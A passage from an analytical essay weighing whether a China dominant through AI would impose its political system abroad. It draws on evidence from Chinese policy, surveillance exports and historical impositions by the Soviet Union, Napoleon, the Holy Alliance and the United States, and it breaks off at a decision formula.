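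In both Hong Kong and Tibet, the Party promised to leave local institutions alone and then destroyed them. Both cases are evidence that China would impose its system on others, but the timing suggests that the Party does this when it feels threatened rather than as soon as it can, and it counts peaceful protest as a threat. China had a garrison in Hong Kong from the first day of its rule in 1997 and could have jailed the opposition then. It waited 23 years, until mass protest had made the city look dangerous and mainland growth had made it much less important economically. In Tibet, too, revolt came first, though Beijing's own policies had provoked it.

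How far this applies to foreign countries depends on what the Party thought it was protecting. China could lose territory to a movement for self-rule in Lhasa or Hong Kong, and a leader who lost territory might not survive politically. A million people marching in Copenhagen would do China no harm. These cases are therefore a good guide to what would happen to Taiwan, but not to what would happen to Denmark. They might become a better guide to Denmark if a dominant China came to see keeping order everywhere as its own responsibility.

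### Exporting revolution under Mao

Under Mao, China tried to change foreign regimes while officially committed to non-interference. It handled this contradiction by separating the roles of the state and the Party. The state maintained relations with foreign governments, while the Party helped rebels trying to overthrow some of them.

The largest effort was in Burma. In June 1967 rioters in Rangoon killed dozens of ethnic Chinese after students defied a ban on wearing Mao badges. Beijing then armed and trained the Communist Party of Burma, whose forces crossed from the Chinese province of Yunnan on 1 January 1968 and held territory along the border for two decades. Beijing also trained Thai and Malayan communists and gave them radio stations in China, which they used to broadcast calls for revolution to their home countries.

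Even then, Beijing backed revolutions partly to punish governments for their foreign policy, not only for ideological reasons. The political scientist Peter Van Ness found that the armed revolutions it endorsed in 1965 were mostly against governments unfriendly to China. Pakistan, a military dictatorship allied with America, had good relations with Beijing and faced no Chinese-backed insurgency. Neither did Cambodia while its ruler, Prince Sihanouk, stayed friendly. This suggests that a government could avoid such an insurgency by deferring to Beijing.

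China also kept several hundred thousand soldiers in North Korea after the war there ended in 1953. When Kim Il Sung purged officials with ties to China in 1956, Beijing and Moscow sent senior envoys to make him take them back. He agreed, then purged them again, and in 1958 Mao withdrew the last troops anyway. Mao therefore put up with a defiant neighbour whose leader he could probably have removed. But North Korea was already communist, so the episode doesn't show whether he would have tolerated a democracy there.

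China stopped supporting the insurgencies because it needed the governments they were fighting. Deng Xiaoping wanted foreign trade and investment, which were hard to get from governments China was trying to overthrow. After Vietnam, a Soviet ally, invaded Cambodia in December 1978, he also wanted Thailand's help in supplying the Cambodian resistance. The Thai communists' radio station stopped broadcasting in July 1979. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister, had told Deng in November 1978 that China's neighbours would not trust it while such broadcasts continued. Deng had the Malayan communists' station closed in 1981.

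An AI victory would remove all of these practical reasons for restraint, but the Party also seems to have lost its belief in world revolution. If practical reasons alone had held it back, some of the old policy should have returned as China grew stronger, and it hasn't. When Maoist rebels fought Nepal's monarchy between 1996 and 2006, Beijing disowned them, and in 2005 it sent arms to the king. A dominant China would need a new motive to try to convert other countries, such as the fear of free societies behind the regime-security argument.

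### Whether ties with China keep autocrats in power

Since the 1980s the more common accusation has been that China props up dictators. Julia Bader, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, tested this claim in *China, autocratic patron?* (2015). She used data from 1993 to 2008 to check whether leaders and regimes lasted longer when they had more state visits, arms deals, aid projects, economic cooperation or trade with China.

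Exports to China were the only one of these ties that made a measurable difference. Autocracies that sent a larger share of their exports there survived longer. Bader (2016) explains in *China's rise is not making the world more authoritarian* that neither oil producers nor African countries account for the whole effect. Democratic leaders gained nothing from any of the ties. She concludes that talk of China's influence was overblown, at least for that period.

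The result is fairly convincing because Bader had reasons to expect a different one. She argued in her thesis, *China, autocratic cooperation and autocratic survival*, that an autocratic power should prefer other states to be autocratic too. Exports, the only one of the five ties that mattered, are also the least political. A Chinese smelter that buys Zambian copper may help Zambia's president through the tax revenue, but that is not why it buys the copper.

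But her data end in 2008, before Xi Jinping took power, the Belt and Road Initiative began and China did most of its overseas lending. China may also matter as one of a group of autocracies. *Ties to the Rest*, which uses a similar survival analysis, finds that links with other autocracies prolong authoritarian rule. An autocrat who can turn to Moscow and Riyadh as well as Beijing may be safer than his ties to any one of them would suggest.

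Bader also explains how non-interference can strengthen autocrats, since China deals only with the government in power, whatever that government does. In 2005 Chinese leaders welcomed Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, with a 21-gun salute just after his troops had massacred protesters in the city of Andijan. In 2008 a shipload of Chinese arms set out for Zimbabwe just after a disputed election. Helping the current government does little lasting damage where courts and elections are fair, because its opponents may be in power next year, but without fair courts and elections the same ruler keeps receiving the help.

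### Surveillance exports

The evidence of harm is strongest for technology. In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), Carter and Carter studied 153 projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in which the Chinese company Huawei supplied 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They used ratings by country experts from V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy, to examine whether recipient governments went on to filter or shut down the internet, monitor social media and arrest people for their online posts.

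Carter and Carter estimated what would have happened in each recipient country without Huawei. They fitted a statistical model to countries that had received no transfer, adjusted it to match the recipient's own record over at least five earlier years, and projected it forward. The estimated effect is the difference between the projection and what happened. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because repression was rising in many countries anyway and the buyers were poorer and more populous than other countries.

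All four kinds of repression rose in autocracies. Carter and Carter put the increase in filtering, shutdowns and monitoring at 20 to 25 percent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies, and the increase in arrests at about 10 percent. Those figures may be slightly high, since their estimates for filtering range from 0.28 to 0.48, depending on the size of the transfer, and that is 13 to 22 percent of the 2.22 gap they report. The effects tended to grow with time, and after ten years shutdowns had risen by about 35 percent of the gap.

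They find no clear or consistent effect in democracies, and think courts, independent media and civil society explain the difference from autocracies. In 2020 Costa Rican prosecutors raided the president's offices because his staff had been collecting confidential data on citizens, and he disbanded the unit responsible. There may still be an effect in democracies. For social media monitoring, the estimates for democracies are between half and three quarters as large as those for autocracies, but too imprecise to be statistically significant. Zambia's elected government also used Huawei equipment to track and arrest journalists.

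Carter and Carter checked some other explanations. Broadband and telephone subscriptions had no such effect, so the expansion of the internet in general probably doesn't explain the repression. Chinese aid, weapons and loans had no effect on the ratings either, which suggests that the experts weren't simply assuming that a country full of Chinese projects must be repressive. Carter and Carter couldn't check which products were responsible, because Huawei keeps its contracts secret. A network of police cameras and a training course for students both count as transfers.

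None of this looks like a campaign to convert other countries to China's political system. Carter and Carter found that, after controlling for other differences between countries, autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive Huawei equipment. The best predictors were a large population, low income and earlier Chinese aid, much as one would expect of a company selling cheap equipment with state-backed loans. Chinese facial recognition does go disproportionately to non-democracies with a history of unrest, according to research by Beraja and colleagues that Carter and Carter cite, but this could be because those governments are more interested in buying it.

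Some Huawei staff have helped governments spy on opponents, beyond selling them equipment. In Uganda, police had put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician who had become the leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni. Huawei engineers who shared an office with the police helped them use it to intercept his encrypted messages and track him. Carter and Carter don't show that Beijing ordered this. The engineers may have been providing customer service, though the effect on Wine was much the same either way.

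### Training and propaganda

China also tries to persuade foreign officials through training programmes. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, obtained 1,691 files from China's Ministry of Commerce describing 795 online programmes for foreign officials in 2021 and 2022, with 21,123 participants. Its report, *A Global South with Chinese characteristics*, classes about a quarter of the programmes as clearly authoritarian, meaning they taught practices such as state control over the media, information and the population, and another tenth as potentially authoritarian. Even courses on beekeeping and bamboo began with a briefing on principles from the Party's latest meetings. A seminar on port management for Central and Eastern European officials included sessions on China's reforms, its fight against poverty and its handling of Covid.

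The files disprove the claim that China has no interest at all in teaching its system to others, but they are weaker evidence of how hard it tries. One researcher devised the categories and did the coding, working from course outlines without the lectures. She did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, and an official who came to learn about bees may not have been persuaded by an hour on the Party plenum. One of the port-management lecturers had argued elsewhere that multi-party politics would break China apart, which is a claim only about China, but he had also called changes of government through elections wasteful, a criticism that applies to every democracy.

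The Nyerere Leadership School in Tanzania, which opened in 2022 with support from the Chinese Communist Party's training academy, comes closer to deliberate autocracy promotion. It teaches members of southern African parties that have mostly governed since independence. Just Security describes its purpose as helping them hold on to state power. Results have been mixed at best. South Africa's African National Congress, one of the parties involved, lost its majority in 2024 and formed a coalition with its main rival.

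Ordinary people may be easier to persuade than this suggests. *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (Mattingly et al., 2025) reports an experiment that showed real government videos to people in 19 countries on six continents. According to *Can China Sell the "China Model" to a Global Audience?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, the researchers randomly assigned 6,276 people to watch two Chinese videos, two American videos, one of each, or, as a control, films about nature. Participants then said whether they would prefer a Chinese or an American political system for their own country.

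In the control group, 16 percent chose China's political system over the American one, compared with 54 percent of those who had seen the Chinese videos. (SCCEI's headline gives the gain as 41 percent, which doesn't match these figures.) The American videos raised support for the American system by only 8 points, but it started at 84 percent and had little room to rise. The Chinese videos worked mainly by convincing people that China's government was competent and delivered growth, and few viewers came away thinking it was democratic.

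A swing of 38 points is very large, but respondents answered just after watching, and outside the study nobody has to watch Chinese state television. When people saw one video from each side, the Chinese gain shrank to 6 points, which is probably closer to the effect of propaganda in an open society. A hegemon that controlled what people saw could produce an effect closer to 38 points, so it matters whether other sources survive.

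### How China responds to uprisings

If the Party wanted more autocracies, popular revolts would be its best opportunities, since a little help to one side might settle the outcome. *China in the EU's Southern and Eastern Neighbourhoods* (Arco Escriche, 2025) covers seven countries between 2010 and 2024: Tunisia, Egypt, Libya, Syria, Ukraine, Belarus and Georgia. It found that China dealt with whoever won, prioritised stability and its commercial interests, and gave autocrats limited material help.

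Tunisia is the most revealing case. Its Jasmine Revolution in early 2011 frightened the Party, which censored the word "jasmine" and suppressed attempts at similar protests in twelve Chinese cities. But that March a Chinese vice foreign minister went to Tunis, said China respected the Tunisian people's choice and announced $6 million in aid. China later congratulated the winner of Tunisia's 2014 presidential election.

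So the Party feared a foreign democracy's example and responded at home. This counts only somewhat against the regime-security argument for imposition, because in 2011 China had no practical way to reverse a revolution in North Africa. Arco Escriche's main exception is Syria, where China used its UN Security Council veto to shield Bashar al-Assad from international pressure. She attributes this to a general objection to foreign-backed regime change, which NATO had just helped bring about in Libya, rather than to any attachment to Assad.

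China's statements about its neighbours have been more partisan. *Conceptualising autocracy promotion as commercialisation* (Sciorati, 2025) compares official Chinese statements on protests in Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan. When a disputed election set off unrest in Kyrgyzstan in 2020, China called for dialogue and stability. When Kazakhstan's government killed protesters in January 2022, China praised the president's firmness and repeated his claim that foreign-trained terrorists were to blame. Sciorati calls this "autocracy commercialisation" and explains in Asia Times that China markets autocratic practices as sensible solutions to local problems, adjusting its pitch to the customer as a company would.

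The idea usefully explains how autocratic habits can spread without a shared ideology like Soviet communism. But its definition is very broad because it doesn't require intent. Most foreign ministries respond to riots next door by calling for dialogue and stability. Kyrgyzstan became more autocratic afterwards, under a president whom China quickly recognised, but that does not show that Chinese statements contributed much.

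### Demands on democracies

China has been more demanding with democracies, though about different things. In November 2020 its embassy in Canberra gave Australian journalists a list of fourteen grievances. Some were about foreign policy, such as Australia's statements on the South China Sea and its call for an inquiry into the origins of Covid. Others were about Australian law and business, including the ban on Huawei from Australia's 5G network and legislation against foreign interference. Several were about speech, including complaints about a critical think tank that received government money, members of parliament who condemned the Chinese Communist Party, and unfriendly media coverage.

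An Australian government would have had to restrict its own parliament and press to satisfy the whole list, but nothing on it concerned how Australians choose their government. The list belongs on the second and third rungs of the ladder (deference in foreign policy and limits on speech), though it also includes some commercial complaints.

China backed the demands with tariffs of about 80 percent on Australian barley and up to 218 percent on wine, and with restrictions on coal, beef, timber and lobster. The pressure mostly failed, since Australia was rich and many of its exporters found other buyers. Australia kept its interference laws and its ban on Huawei, and China gradually lifted the restrictions after a new Australian government took a friendlier tone in 2022.

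Chinese pressure has worked better when China demanded less. After the Nobel committee in Oslo gave the 2010 peace prize to Liu Xiaobo, a jailed Chinese dissident, China froze relations with Norway, although the Norwegian government does not choose the winners. To end the freeze in 2016, Norway declared that it would not support actions that undermined China's core interests. Companies tend to give in sooner. In 2019, after a basketball executive tweeted support for Hong Kong's protesters, Chinese television stopped showing games from America's National Basketball Association, and the league rushed to limit the damage.

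China reaches furthest into other countries when it pressures exiles. By Freedom House's count, ten governments account for 80 percent of recorded cases of cross-border repression since 2014, and China accounts for the most. In friendly or weak states, local authorities often act on China's behalf, as when Thailand sent 40 Uyghurs back to China in February 2025. In democracies, Chinese agents usually have to act without help from the local police, by threatening exiles directly or questioning their relatives in China. Since 2023, the Hong Kong police have offered bounties of up to HK$1 million for activists living in countries such as Britain and Australia. Foreign citizenship offers exiles only limited protection. Gui Minhai, a Hong Kong publisher with a Swedish passport, disappeared from his flat in Thailand in 2015, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to ten years in prison.

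China has also tried to influence the choice of leaders, the fourth rung. A Canadian public inquiry concluded in January 2025 that China was the most active foreign state interfering in Canada's democratic institutions. Its targets included politicians who had criticised Beijing. The inquiry also found that foreign interference had not changed which party governed.

### Intent, effect and the ladder

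Researchers disagree about whether to call much of this conduct autocracy promotion. An analyst at the Center for European Policy Analysis, writing in Just Security, thinks the term obviously fits because China trains police, finances regimes that others isolate, sells surveillance systems and protects dictators at the United Nations. The political scientist Oisín Tansey wants to reserve the term for states that intend to strengthen autocracy as a form of government and are ideologically committed to it. Arco Escriche finds little autocracy promotion by that standard.

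Tansey's definition requires ideological commitment, which makes it too strict for predicting what a hegemon would do. If China abolished foreign elections purely out of fear, its actions would not meet the definition, but the effect on voters would be the same. *China's active defence against democracy promotion* argues, much as Weiss does, that the purpose of Xi's ideological work abroad is defensive and that the help it gives to autocracy worldwide is a by-product.

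This by-product could grow a great deal even if China's intent never changed. Suppose a dominant China offered every government excellent AI for policing, with no political conditions, and dealt only with whoever was in office. Autocrats would become nearly impossible to remove. Some elected leaders would use the system against their opponents, as Zambia's did, and those in countries with weak courts might get away with it. Over a few decades, many countries could stop having competitive elections, even though nobody in Beijing had wanted that. If Carter and Carter are right about what protects democracies, strong democracies would last longest.

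China's deliberate demands on foreign countries have often reached the second and third rungs, and occasionally the fourth. Outside the territory it claims, China has not forced a change of regime since it gave up on the insurgencies. It has ruled directly only in places it regards as Chinese. This record fits deference better than either alternative, although China may have stopped there because its reach is limited.

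Mongolia is the best test of that last possibility. It has held competitive elections since 1990, borders China, has about 3.5 million people and sends the great majority of its exports to China. It is the neighbouring democracy that the Party could most easily pressure. When the Dalai Lama visited in November 2016, China suspended talks on a loan and imposed new fees on goods crossing the border. Within weeks, Mongolia's foreign minister said the government would not invite him again. China accepted this and did not interfere in Mongolia's elections. Russia, Mongolia's only other neighbour, would not welcome a Chinese takeover, but a hegemon would not have to consider Russia's reaction.

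## When dominant states have imposed their institutions on others

China has always faced some constraints in dealing with a country like Mongolia. Other great powers have faced fewer with their own weak neighbours, and they have often used that freedom to choose those neighbours' institutions.

### Owen's list of impositions

John Owen, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, identifies 198 cases between 1555 and 2000 of states imposing domestic institutions on others by force in *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions* (2002). He includes cases where an army rescued a friendly monarchy from rebels, but not aid, sanctions, propaganda, or invasions that only replaced one king with another. For a later book, *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (2010), Owen went back to 1510 and found slightly more than 200.

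*Review Essay on John M. Owen* (Haas, 2012) groups the cases into three periods, 1520–1650, 1770–1850 and 1917 onward. In the first, Catholics and Protestants fought over which church a state should uphold. In the second, republicans and constitutionalists fought absolute monarchs, and in the twentieth century communists, fascists and liberal democrats fought one another. Between these periods, rulers who disagreed about the best form of government mostly tolerated each other's institutions.

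Owen's *The Ideas-Power Nexus* lists liberal democracies, as well as monarchies and communist and fascist regimes, among the states that have used force to spread or preserve their own systems. States that did this once tended to do it again. Their targets were mostly strategically located countries already in turmoil.

Owen thinks rulers impose their institutions on other countries because an ideological rival threatens them in two ways. Its success elsewhere may encourage dissidents at home, and it may gain allies among governments that share its beliefs. When a smaller country falls into revolt, whichever side wins will probably lean towards the great power it agrees with. A great power can protect itself against both dangers by sending troops to put its sympathisers in office and giving the country institutions that will keep them there. Owen therefore sees the institutions as partly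 a means of control, even if the ruler also sincerely believes in them.

The regime-security argument rests on the same fear about dissidents, so Owen's history gives it some support. Kings and revolutionaries acted on that fear long before the Chinese Communist Party existed. Owen's list is a good guide to the circumstances in which states impose their institutions. But it contains only impositions, so it doesn't show how often a strong state left a weak neighbour's institutions alone when it could have changed them. That makes it a poor guide to how likely an unrivalled hegemon would be to impose its own.

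### Gunitsky's waves and the example of 1945

Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, explains why impositions and other changes of regime come in bursts. In *Aftershocks* (2017) he studies *hegemonic shocks*, moments when great powers suddenly rise or fall. He counts four in the twentieth century: the two world wars, the Great Depression and the Soviet collapse. After each of them, many countries moved towards the regime of whichever power had come out ahead. He gives three mechanisms:

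- Coercion. Just after a shock, occupying another country costs less than usual and seems more legitimate. The winner becomes more likely to intervene, and more likely to impose its own regime when it does.
- Inducement. The winner has more trade, aid and protection to offer, which strengthens local politicians who favour its institutions.
- Emulation. Foreigners take the winner's success as proof that its regime works, and they abandon the loser's.

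In an earlier article, *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), Gunitsky found that shifts in hegemonic power helped to explain the waves even after he controlled for conditions inside each country and for countries copying one another.

All three mechanisms operated after 1945. The Red Army had driven the Germans out of most of Eastern Europe and stayed, and by 1949 communists were firmly in control from East Germany to Bulgaria. American occupiers oversaw new democratic constitutions in western Germany and Japan. In the rest of Western Europe the United States relied more on inducement. It gave about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, and before Italy's election in April 1948 American officials warned that a communist government would get none of it. Emulation is harder to separate from the effects of force and money, but the prestige of the Soviet victory probably helped the French communists.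 They won more than a quarter of the vote in 1946, when there were no Soviet troops in France.

Gunitsky finds that new democracies often fail once the pressure of a shock has passed, because many lack the conditions that sustain democracy. The fascist and communist waves ended differently. Foreign armies destroyed the fascist regimes. Soviet force upheld the communist regimes until 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that he would not use it again, and they fell within months. An autocracy imposed from abroad may therefore need few local supporters as long as the dominant state remains willing to defend it.

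Why a hegemon would want to impose anything is less clear from the book. Kyle Lascurettes, one of the reviewers in Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (2019), objects that Gunitsky has no theory of what motivates hegemons, who sometimes promote their own regime and sometimes don't bother. Gunitsky grants this in his reply, but suggests that much depends on how constrained the hegemon is and how threatened it feels. He applies the idea to the United States:

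| Period | Constraints on the United States | Threats it faced | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1918 | Considerable in Europe | Few | Little direct promotion of democracy |
| After 1945 | Fewer | Serious, from the Soviet Union | Occupations, rebuilding and aid |
| After the Soviet collapse | Fewer still | Few | Less appetite for military imposition |
| After September 2001 | Still few | Serious, in the eyes of its leaders | New regimes by force in Afghanistan and Iraq |

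Four episodes from the history of one democracy can't establish a rule, and Gunitsky offers the pattern only as a description. It does suggest that freedom of action alone doesn't lead a dominant state to impose its institutions, since the United States was freer in the 1990s than in the late 1940s but imposed less. Ming China also asked the most of Korea when it felt threatened. A hegemon with overwhelming AI would face almost no constraints, so if this pattern held, its conduct would depend on how threatened it felt.

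The last row of the table is the worrying one, because it shows that a state with few constraints can respond very ambitiously to a limited threat. The attacks of September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people but did not endanger American supremacy. The United States still went on to overthrow two governments, one of which had no part in the attacks.

Gunitsky describes China as "largely non-proselytizing" so far, but he thinks this is unlikely to last, given the history of other rising powers. But most of those powers were competing with an ideological rival as they rose, and China would no longer be doing so if it had already achieved dominance.

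### Where the Soviet Union stopped

In 1945 Stalin told the Yugoslav communist Milovan Djilas that whoever occupies a territory "also imposes on it his own social system". He did not always do so. Soviet troops occupied eastern Austria for ten years, but Austria kept its elected government. They left northern Norway in 1945 and the Danish island of Bornholm in 1946. Finland, which they never occupied, kept its elections, but its press had to be cautious. But the Red Army had left Czechoslovakia by the end of 1945, and local communists still took power there in 1948.

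Strategic position explains some of the difference. Poland lay on the route Germany had used to invade the Soviet Union and on the supply line to the Soviet troops now in Germany, so Stalin would not risk a hostile Polish government. Finland also mattered, because its old border ran close to Leningrad. But Stalin had moved the border farther from the city, and a defence treaty and a leased naval base near Helsinki reduced most of the remaining danger.

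Local collaborators made it easier for a dominant state to impose its institutions, but they were not indispensable. The Czechoslovak communists won 38 percent of the vote in a free election in 1946 and controlled the police, so they needed little Soviet help. Hungary's communists won only 17 percent in November 1945, against 57 percent for the Smallholders' Party. They still took over within a few years, because they ran the political police and had Soviet troops behind them. When Béla Kovács, the Smallholders' former general secretary, resisted in 1947, the Soviets arrested him.

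Austria's communists were even weaker, with about 5 percent of the vote. Stalin might still have put them in power, as he did in neighbouring Hungary, but Soviet troops held only part of Austria, and American, British and French troops held the rest. A takeover in the Soviet zone would have split the country and pushed the larger part of it towards the West. In 1955 Stalin's successors withdrew their troops in return for Austria's promise of neutrality. The presence of a rival's army is probably the main reason Austria, unlike Hungary, had free elections during the Cold War.

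Moscow's later treatment of its allies suggests that it feared political freedom in those countries more than an independent foreign policy. In 1956, Soviet troops crushed Hungary's revolutionary government, which was both restoring competing parties and leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, so it is hard to say which of the two mattered more to Moscow. Czechoslovakia in 1968 is a clearer case. Its communist leader, Alexander Dubček, repeatedly promised to stay in the alliance, but he had allowed a free press, and the communist leaders of East Germany and Soviet Ukraine warned that his ideas were reaching their own people. The Soviet Union and four of its allies invaded that August. Moscow tolerated Romania, which refused to take part and often pursued its own foreign policy, because Romania's communist party kept firm control of the country.

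The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 is some of the best evidence that an autocratic hegemon may overthrow a government for setting a bad example, even when that government's foreign policy is loyal. Moscow left the institutions of Finland and Austria alone, though both had freer presses than Czechoslovakia. This was probably because a free press in a communist country suggested to Soviet citizens that their own system could change, while Finland and Austria had never had that system. If the Chinese Communist Party reasoned the same way, it would have more to fear from free elections in Vietnam, another one-party communist state, than from free elections in Denmark.

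### Monarchs defending monarchy

The Holy Alliance is perhaps the closest precedent for a hegemon that imposes its system out of fear. The rulers of Russia, Austria and Prussia founded it in 1815, just after they and Britain had defeated Napoleon. They feared another revolution like the French one. They had no wish to conquer Europe for monarchy, which already prevailed almost everywhere.

In July 1820 an uprising in Naples forced the king to accept a constitution. He had promised Austria in a secret treaty not to adopt institutions at odds with those of Austria's Italian provinces. At Troppau that autumn, the monarchies of Austria, Prussia and Russia declared that they could use force to bring a state back into line after a revolution. An Austrian army marched into Naples in March 1821 and restored the king's full powers. With the three monarchies' approval, France did the same for the king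 of Spain in 1823. In 1849 Russia sent almost 200,000 soldiers to help Austria put down a revolution in Hungary.

But the monarchs tolerated some republics. They recognised Switzerland's neutrality in 1815 and did not try to impose a king. They did object to its newspapers and to the political refugees it sheltered, and in 1823 the Swiss authorities gave in and called on the cantons to restrain both. Such limits on speech and asylum are the third rung on the ladder of demands, and a dominant China might ask almost exactly the same of a distant democracy. The Swiss were lucky, though, that their republic was old rather than the product of a recent revolution, and that the great powers around them preferred a neutral buffer to a quarrel over the territory.

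### Compliant and similar governments

Hegemons often care more about what a foreign government does than about how it came to power. A *compliant* government does what the hegemon wants, while a *similar* one holds power under the same kind of rules as the hegemon's own. A government can be either without being the other, and when a hegemon has to choose between compliance and similarity, its choice shows which it wanted more.

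Napoleon wanted states near France to adopt similar institutions and to obey him. He made his brothers kings of Holland, Westphalia and Spain, and in 1807 he gave Westphalia a constitution and his own legal code. He told his brother Jérôme, its new king, that such a government would protect Westphalia from Prussia better than fortresses could. Similar institutions did not guarantee obedience, however. Another brother, Louis, sided with his Dutch subjects, resisted conscription and did little to stop smuggling with Britain, so Napoleon annexed Holland in 1810.

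By contrast, Napoleon let Prussia and Austria, great powers he had beaten, keep their dynasties and institutions. He took land and money from them, limited the size of their armies and made them join his trade war against Britain. These demands sit on the two lowest rungs of the ladder. He may have stopped there only because he could not have governed both countries while he was still at war with Britain, and later in Spain.

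Wartime Japan cared even less whether other governments resembled its own. It set up a monarchy in Manchuria under the last Qing emperor, a Nationalist one-party government in Nanjing and a republic in the Philippines, and Japanese officers closely controlled all three. Thailand, which became an ally, kept its own government. From 1940, Japan let French colonial officials keep governing Indochina because they supplied rice, rubber and military bases. It removed them only in March 1945, when France was free again and the Japanese expected the French in Indochina to help an American landing.

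Democracies have also helped to install autocracies abroad. *Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke, 2018) counts more than sixty covert American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War, about two thirds of which supported authoritarian forces. The United States helped to overthrow an elected prime minister in Iran in 1953 and an elected president in Guatemala in 1954, and dictatorships followed in both countries. American leaders believed in democracy at home, but they feared that these governments would drift towards communism, and a reliable autocrat seemed safer.

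This preference outlasted the Cold War. In 1991 the United States had half a million troops in the Gulf and no rival superpower willing to stop it. It drove Iraq out of Kuwait and restored the emir, who had suspended the country's parliament five years earlier. American officials encouraged him to hold elections, which he did in 1992, but the United States did not replace the monarchy.

This seems to contradict Owen's finding that states usually promote their own institutions. Part of the explanation is that he and O'Rourke counted different things. Owen left out covert plots and invasions that changed only the ruler, the cases where one would expect a hegemon to settle for compliance. An occupying army is also expensive, so a government that sends one is more likely to want a lasting result.

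Dominant states' preference for compliant governments is less reassuring when the dominant state is an autocracy. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs argued in 2006 that interveners tend to favour autocrats because a ruler who doesn't depend on voters can more easily give a foreign patron what it wants. This gave the United States a reason to act against its ideals, whereas China might well find that the most compliant governments are also the ones most like its own. The Chinese Communist Party could therefore end up installing dictators because they are compliant, even if it had no interest in exporting its system.

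Autocrats don't reliably obey, though. Yugoslavia's Tito ran a one-party communist state and broke with Stalin in 1948, while Finland's elected politicians rarely gave Moscow serious trouble. A dictator is a better client than an elected government mainly where voters strongly oppose what the dominant state wants.

### What happens after an imposition

Rulers installed by a foreign army often disappoint the state that sent it. Alexander Downes, a political scientist at George Washington University, compiled two centuries of foreign-imposed regime changes for his book *Catastrophic Success* (2021), including cases in which the intervener replaced only the leader. According to the Institute for Security and Conflict Studies, which he co-directs, he finds that imposed changes make civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely. They also do not reduce the likelihood of conflict between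 the intervener and its target, which is usually one of their main purposes.

A leader installed by a foreign state has to satisfy both his patron and his own people, and they seldom want the same things. Rwanda helped put Laurent Kabila in power in Congo in 1997. Many Congolese resented the Rwandan officers around him, so a year later he sent them home, and Rwanda invaded again. Downes (2021), in *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change and the Survival of Leaders*, argues that leaders are most likely to fall violently when their patrons install them but pay little attention to the institutions that might support them.

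More than 40 percent of countries where outsiders impose regime change have a civil war within ten years, according to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*. That figure overstates the effect of intervention because, as Owen found, interveners tend to choose countries that are already unstable, and some of these would have had civil wars anyway. Downes and Jonathan Monten addressed this problem in a study of whether imposed regime change leads to democracy. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, lists Germany, Japan and Italy after the Second World War as clear successes, where the victors achieved what they wanted, though at great cost.

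A hegemon could draw opposite lessons from Downes's findings. It could leave foreign leaders in place and bargain with them, since a replacement may be no more obedient and much less secure. Or it could decide that replacing a leader is not enough, and that it should also rebuild the institutions around him and keep troops nearby. The Soviet Union did this in Eastern Europe, and most of its client regimes lasted for forty years. The findings therefore count against limited interventions more than against thorough ones, which have mostly been too expensive to attempt but might become cheaper with AI.

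### Imposition without a rival

Most of these institutions were imposed during struggles between great powers. Stalin wanted a barrier against Germany and later America, Napoleon wanted soldiers and closed ports for his war with Britain, and American officials backed dictators to keep communists out. A hegemon that had defeated every rival would not need a barrier. If rivalry drives imposition, dominance through AI should remove much of the motive.

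In 1999, the political scientist William Wohlforth argued that the United States was so much more powerful than any other state that its dominance ended the contest for hegemony and made the world more peaceful. *Unrest Assured*, an article by Nuno Monteiro, recounts this argument but disagrees that American dominance brought peace. Monteiro argues that a dominant state can still come into conflict with weaker ones that defy it and have no great power to protect them. The United States fought Iraq, Serbia and the Taliban when it no longer had a serious rival.

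Owen's theory gives another reason to expect a secure hegemon to lose interest in imposing its institutions. He thinks ideological conflicts fade when governments stop fearing subversion, and that a greater capacity for repression can reduce this fear. AI would give the Party more of this capacity than any government has had. Haas objects that usually only the winning side relaxes. In the late nineteenth century, when liberal reform was clearly gaining ground in Europe, British leaders could be calm about ideology, but the Russian tsars feared how contact with a republic would affect their society. They therefore resisted an alliance with republican France for years, though they badly needed one against Germany.

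Haas's argument is about which system people find attractive, and a state can win a war without making its system more attractive. In 1945, when Stalin was at the height of his power, his Hungarian allies got 17 percent of the vote. A victorious Party might be in the same position, able to defeat every army but still afraid that its citizens would prefer a system like Denmark's. It would have less reason for this fear if AI had also made China rich and, by its own people's standards, well governed.

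The Holy Alliance is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that victory ends the motive to impose institutions. Its members had completely defeated revolutionary and Napoleonic France and put a king back on the French throne. Less than six years later, Austria invaded Naples over a constitution because it feared revolution at home, although no great power was using Naples against it. The monarchs were right to be afraid, since revolutions broke out in Vienna and Berlin in 1848, but a Party with AI policing might have nothing comparable to fear.

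A lack of resistance has not always been enough to make dominant states impose their institutions. The United States could have abolished the Kuwaiti monarchy in 1991, and Stalin could have kept Bornholm, but neither had a strong enough reason. When a dominant state did have a reason, the outcome often depended on resistance, as the contrast between Austria and Hungary suggests. AI-based dominance would remove the protection that rivals used to give small states, so a fear that once led a dominant state only to threaten them could now lead it to invade.

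That fear has mostly been about neighbours. Naples was close to Austria's Italian provinces, and Czechoslovakia bordered Soviet Ukraine. None of the autocracies described here imposed its regime on a distant, harmless country merely for setting a bad example. That is encouraging for a country like Uruguay, but distance also limited what these autocracies could do. In 1817 Tsar Alexander I sold Spain a squadron of warships to help it recover its American colonies, where rebels were founding republics. Several of the ships were rotten, and Britain, which controlled the Atlantic, did not want Spain to succeed.

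## Whether overwhelming AI power would remove the reasons for restraint

Tsar Alexander could not get an army across the Atlantic, but a hegemon with overwhelming AI could send one anywhere and might need few soldiers there. Distance and expense would protect a country like Uruguay much less than they used to. Some of the motives for interfering in Uruguay would also weaken, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

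### A simple decision rule

A hegemon that weighs gains against costs will impose its system on a country when

S + I > C + K + B

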